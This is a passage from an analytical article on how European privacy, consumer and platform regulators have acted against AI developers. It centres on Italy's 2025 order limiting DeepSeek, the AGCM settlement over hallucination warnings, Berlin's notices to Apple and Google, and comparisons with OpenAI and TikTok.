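Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the Irish DPC also reviewed the company's assessment of the privacy risks, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. These checks may protect people from problems with a new product, but they do not settle whether OpenAI trained its earlier models lawfully.

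The Irish DPC has gone further with other developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, which then agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Both cases concerned current or planned training, which a regulator can still stop. The DPC could now only punish OpenAI for ChatGPT's launch, and it would first have to establish that it has the power to do so.

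In November 2025 the EU adopted a separate regulation on GDPR procedure, which sets deadlines for cross-border investigations and applies from April 2027. It played no part in the Rome judgment. The deadlines could reduce delays in future cases after a file reaches the lead authority, but they do not address whether that authority may punish conduct that ended before the company established itself in that authority's country.

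## DeepSeek, Italy's block and Germany's request to the app stores

DeepSeek has no office or subsidiary outside China, so each national regulator in the EU can open its own case against it. Its chatbot became available on the web, including from Italy, on 2 November 2023, and the company released a phone app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Both dates come from a decision by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), which later dealt with DeepSeek under consumer law.

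The app topped the download lists within two weeks. In late January the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante about DeepSeek's use of personal data, the lawyer D'Ottavio writes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two companies behind the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek, and gave them 20 days to answer. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. Romano adds that the Garante asked what data the models had been trained on and what the companies had told people whose data they had copied from websites.

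The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told the news agency ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether this "was down to us or not". In a reply dated the same day, DeepSeek said that it had removed the app itself, that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that it was not subject to the GDPR. Its claim not to have entered the market seems inconsistent with having had an app in the Italian stores to remove.

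### The order of 30 January

On 30 January, before the 20 days had run out, the Garante checked the service and found that the app was gone but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in normally.

The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, and that the GDPR therefore applied. It barely argued the point, even though DeepSeek had not advertised in Italy and its terms of use were in English only. The conclusion still seems right, though the app is better evidence for it than the website. DeepSeek had put the app in the Italian stores, and the chatbot answered Italian questions in Italian.

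The order itself, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists these violations.

| GDPR provision | What the Garante found |
|---|---|
| Article 31 (cooperation) | DeepSeek's reply left the main questions about its processing unanswered |
| Articles 12 to 14 (information) | The privacy policy was incomplete and in English only |
| Article 6 (legal basis) | The policy did not give a precise legal basis for each use of data |
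| Chapter III (people's rights) | Without this information, people could not properly exercise their rights |
| Article 32 (security) | DeepSeek stored users' data in China without the required safeguards |
| Article 27 (representative) | DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU |

Some of these findings are stronger than others. Once the GDPR applied, nobody could dispute that DeepSeek lacked the required representative. The finding on legal basis is closer to a second complaint about information, because a company can have a legal basis without stating it. The Garante did not explain why storage in China was insecure, and it did not rely on the GDPR's separate rules on sending data abroad, which Berlin's authority used five months later. The order also shows signs of haste, since it dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was signed.

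The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) to impose a "definitive limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy, effective as soon as DeepSeek received the order. D'Ottavio reads the limitation as a ban that lasts until DeepSeek has fixed the problems. The Garante kept its investigation open and reserved the right to take further measures. Because there was no lead authority to bypass, it did not need the GDPR's urgent procedure, which has a three-month limit. DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge the order in court. If it disobeyed, it risked the higher level of GDPR fines and a criminal penalty under Italy's privacy code.

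### What the order changed

The Garante said in the headline of its announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it "blocks DeepSeek", but the order binds only the two Chinese companies and contains no instruction to internet providers. As with ChatGPT in 2023, a block depended on the developer. DeepSeek's website still worked for the Italian authorities more than ten months later. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into the chatbot, and it replied in Italian.

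The one visible change, the app's disappearance, came before the order. TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* (2025) documented it with screenshots. Given the timing, the Garante's questions probably prompted the removal, but the AGCM described it as voluntary and dated it to after 29 January.

The order still appears to be in force. It has no end date, and Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary published on 2 July 2026, lists it first among the regulator's major actions of the year. The summary mentions no fine, withdrawal or other outcome. If DeepSeek is still processing what people in Italy type into its website, it is violating the order, apparently without consequences.

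### A settlement with the competition authority

The AGCM, which enforces consumer and competition law, made the narrower complaint that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers, often called hallucinations. The only warning in the chat window was a line in English, "AI-generated, for reference only", even when the user wrote in Italian.

The AGCM tried to notify DeepSeek of its investigation on 2 April 2025 but got no response, so it published the notice in its weekly bulletin on 16 June. In late August DeepSeek asked to see the file. By September DeepSeek had hired the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher, attended a hearing and proposed remedies in its *Formulario impegni* (2025). It improved them twice before the AGCM accepted them on 16 December.

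DeepSeek promised to place a permanent warning in Italian under the box where users type, and another on the registration page. It would add an extra warning to answers on medical, legal or financial subjects. It would also show its terms of use in Italian to anyone connecting from an Italian internet address, train its staff in Italian consumer law and work on reducing false answers. It had 90 days to do this. The AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, but made the promises binding. Breaking them can bring fines of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reported the decision in January. In April, according to Reuters, the AGCM announced it again alongside similar settlements with France's Mistral and a Turkish company.

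So DeepSeek is willing to deal with a European regulator, at least on some terms. Banners and a translation cost little, the company admitted nothing, and it could keep serving Italian users, whereas the Garante had told it to stop. Fear of a fine probably doesn't explain the difference, because the AGCM would have as much trouble as the Garante collecting money in China. DeepSeek may also have been better prepared in September, when it had Italian lawyers, than in January, when it answered within a day.

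The settlement also weakens DeepSeek's position on privacy law, because it is hard to argue that the company does not offer a service to people in Italy when it shows them Italian terms. The AGCM said these terms would be the first adaptation of DeepSeek's website for any country.

The AGCM's decision required DeepSeek to improve its service for Italian users but did not mention the Garante's earlier order forbidding DeepSeek to process those users' data. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms, and it reserved the right to act. The AGCM disagreed, because the chatbot searches the web only if the user switches that function on. It had tested the comparison by asking both the chatbot and Google how they were, and Google returned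 results about a song by Dalida.

### Berlin's case against DeepSeek

In Germany the app stayed in the stores, where it had a German description, and it worked in German. This gave Berlin's data protection authority a better argument for applying the GDPR than the Garante had made. According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), the service collected everything users typed, their chat histories and uploaded files, and data on their location, devices and networks. DeepSeek passed this data to processors (companies that handle data on its behalf) in China and stored it on servers there.

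The EU has not recognised China as protecting personal data adequately, so Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires DeepSeek to provide its own safeguards. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that it had not, because DeepSeek had given her office no convincing evidence that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU. Chinese authorities have extensive powers to obtain data from Chinese companies, and users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies there.

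On 6 May 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores, end the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the authority reported the app as illegal content to the Irish companies that run the two stores in Europe, Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland. It had coordinated the move with the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the federal agency that enforces the DSA in Germany.

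### What a DSA notice can do

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful activity, so an app listing can qualify if the app itself breaks the law. The platform must confirm receipt of the notice, examine it promptly, carefully and objectively, and tell the sender its decision, but it does not have to agree with the notice. A regulator's notice has the same legal force under Article 16 as one from an ordinary user.

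The pressure on Apple and Google comes from liability. A platform is normally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Child abuse images would easily meet this test. It is much harder to judge whether Chinese surveillance law deprives German users of equivalent data protection, so Apple and Google have a good argument that Berlin's notice did not put them at risk of liability at all.

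Berlin's authority did not publicly explain why it reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google instead of imposing a fine or a ban. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines and that a block would be a novelty. The authority probably chose the app stores because DeepSeek has nothing in Germany that it could seize and had already ignored a request to stop. Italy's ban had also failed to take the website offline. Apple and Google control how most people get the app and have companies in the EU. Reporting the app also avoids a jurisdictional question, since each German state's authority has powers only in its own state, while anyone can report an app.

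The app was still available in August 2025. Google had refused to remove it, stating "We don't intend to remove the app", and Apple had not replied to the authority, according to Pulse Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google was entitled to refuse if it had examined the notice properly, but Apple would be breaking Article 16 if it never sent a decision. Any such breach would be a matter for the Irish regulator or the European Commission, not the Berlin authority.

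No removal or further formal step was publicly known by early December 2026. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* ends with the notices of 27 June 2025.

### Should app stores decide?

Theodore Christakis, who later criticised the Rome judgment, has two objections to Berlin's approach, which the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises. The first is that there may have been no unlawful "transfer". Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer takes place when one organisation sends data to another in a country outside the EU. A person in Berlin who types a question into a Chinese company's app gives that company the data directly, so the rules on transfers do not apply to that step.

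This is a serious problem for Berlin's finding, but the finding may still stand. The authority also stated that DeepSeek sends the data on to Chinese processors. If those are separate companies, sending them the data seems to be a transfer even under the EDPB's definition, because the GDPR covers DeepSeek, the sender. The authority's short public statement does not name the processors. Even if Christakis is right, DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure under Article 32, the provision Italy used.

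His second objection is that a notice was the wrong tool for Berlin to use, because it leaves private companies to judge a complex privacy dispute. An app could end up illegal in one country and acceptable in another without any binding decision that a court could review. He would have regulators act through platforms only against companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate, and only with a formal order of the kind described in Article 9 of the DSA, which the platform or developer could appeal.

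An order would be better than a notice because it would settle who is responsible for the decision, and Google could not dismiss it with a one-sentence reply. But the DSA only regulates how authorities send such orders, and the power to issue them has to come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at the companies that process the data, and an app store does not control what DeepSeek does with its users' conversations. Unless German law fills this gap, the Berlin authority may not have had the option that Christakis recommends. The notice was a weak measure, but it is understandable that an authority with few others tried it.

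### Other European authorities

Elsewhere in Europe, regulators mostly asked questions or issued warnings. France's authority, the CNIL, announced that it would question DeepSeek about how its system worked and the risks for users, according to Romano. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also asked the company for information, and Belgium's authority received a complaint from a consumer organisation. The Dutch authority warned people to be careful about what they typed into the chatbot and said it would investigate. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the remit of its ChatGPT taskforce to cover enforcing privacy law against AI companies generally. None of these steps restricted what DeepSeek could do with Europeans' data, whereas Italy's order did so on paper.

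### TikTok, with an Irish subsidiary

TikTok is also Chinese-owned, and regulators also objected to its sending Europeans' data to China. Unlike DeepSeek, TikTok has a large Irish company, so the Irish DPC could act as lead authority for the whole EU. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers. These were more clearly transfers than in DeepSeek's case, because TikTok's European business was giving staff of related companies in China access to the data.

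TikTok challenged the decision in the Irish High Court. In June 2026 the court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law and left the fine in place, but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension. TikTok can keep sending data to China in the meantime (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, 2026). *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (The News International, 2026) reports that the court objected to the suspension on procedural grounds and that the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to take new measures.

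A fine against TikTok's Irish subsidiary is a real cost, even if payment takes years, because the company has staff, revenue and more than €900 million set aside for legal matters, as The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026) reports. Having a subsidiary has made less difference to data transfers. After a full investigation, a large fine and a court judgment, European TikTok users' information could still go to China, as DeepSeek users' information could.

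### Copies that DeepSeek does not run

DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, use and modify, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The Italian order covers only processing by the two companies "in the context of the DeepSeek service", and Berlin's notices concern only the app. Neither measure applies to a university in Milan that runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers, or to an American company that offers one through its own website.

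Using a copy of DeepSeek's model run by another organisation can be better for users. Their input goes to that organisation and need not go to China, which may remove the main concern of both authorities. The organisation becomes the controller for that use and has to comply with the GDPR itself. If it is in the EU, a regulator can take action against it through the usual procedures.

The Garante's questions about training are harder to resolve this way. If DeepSeek trained a model unlawfully on people's data, and the model can reproduce some of that data, every copy may be able to reproduce it too. In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB expected organisations that use someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully. DeepSeek did not tell even the Garante where its training data came from, so a small company that has downloaded the model has little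 chance of finding out. An authority could order that company to stop using its copy, but it would have to find and pursue each user separately. DeepSeek could not recall the files people have already downloaded, even if ordered to.
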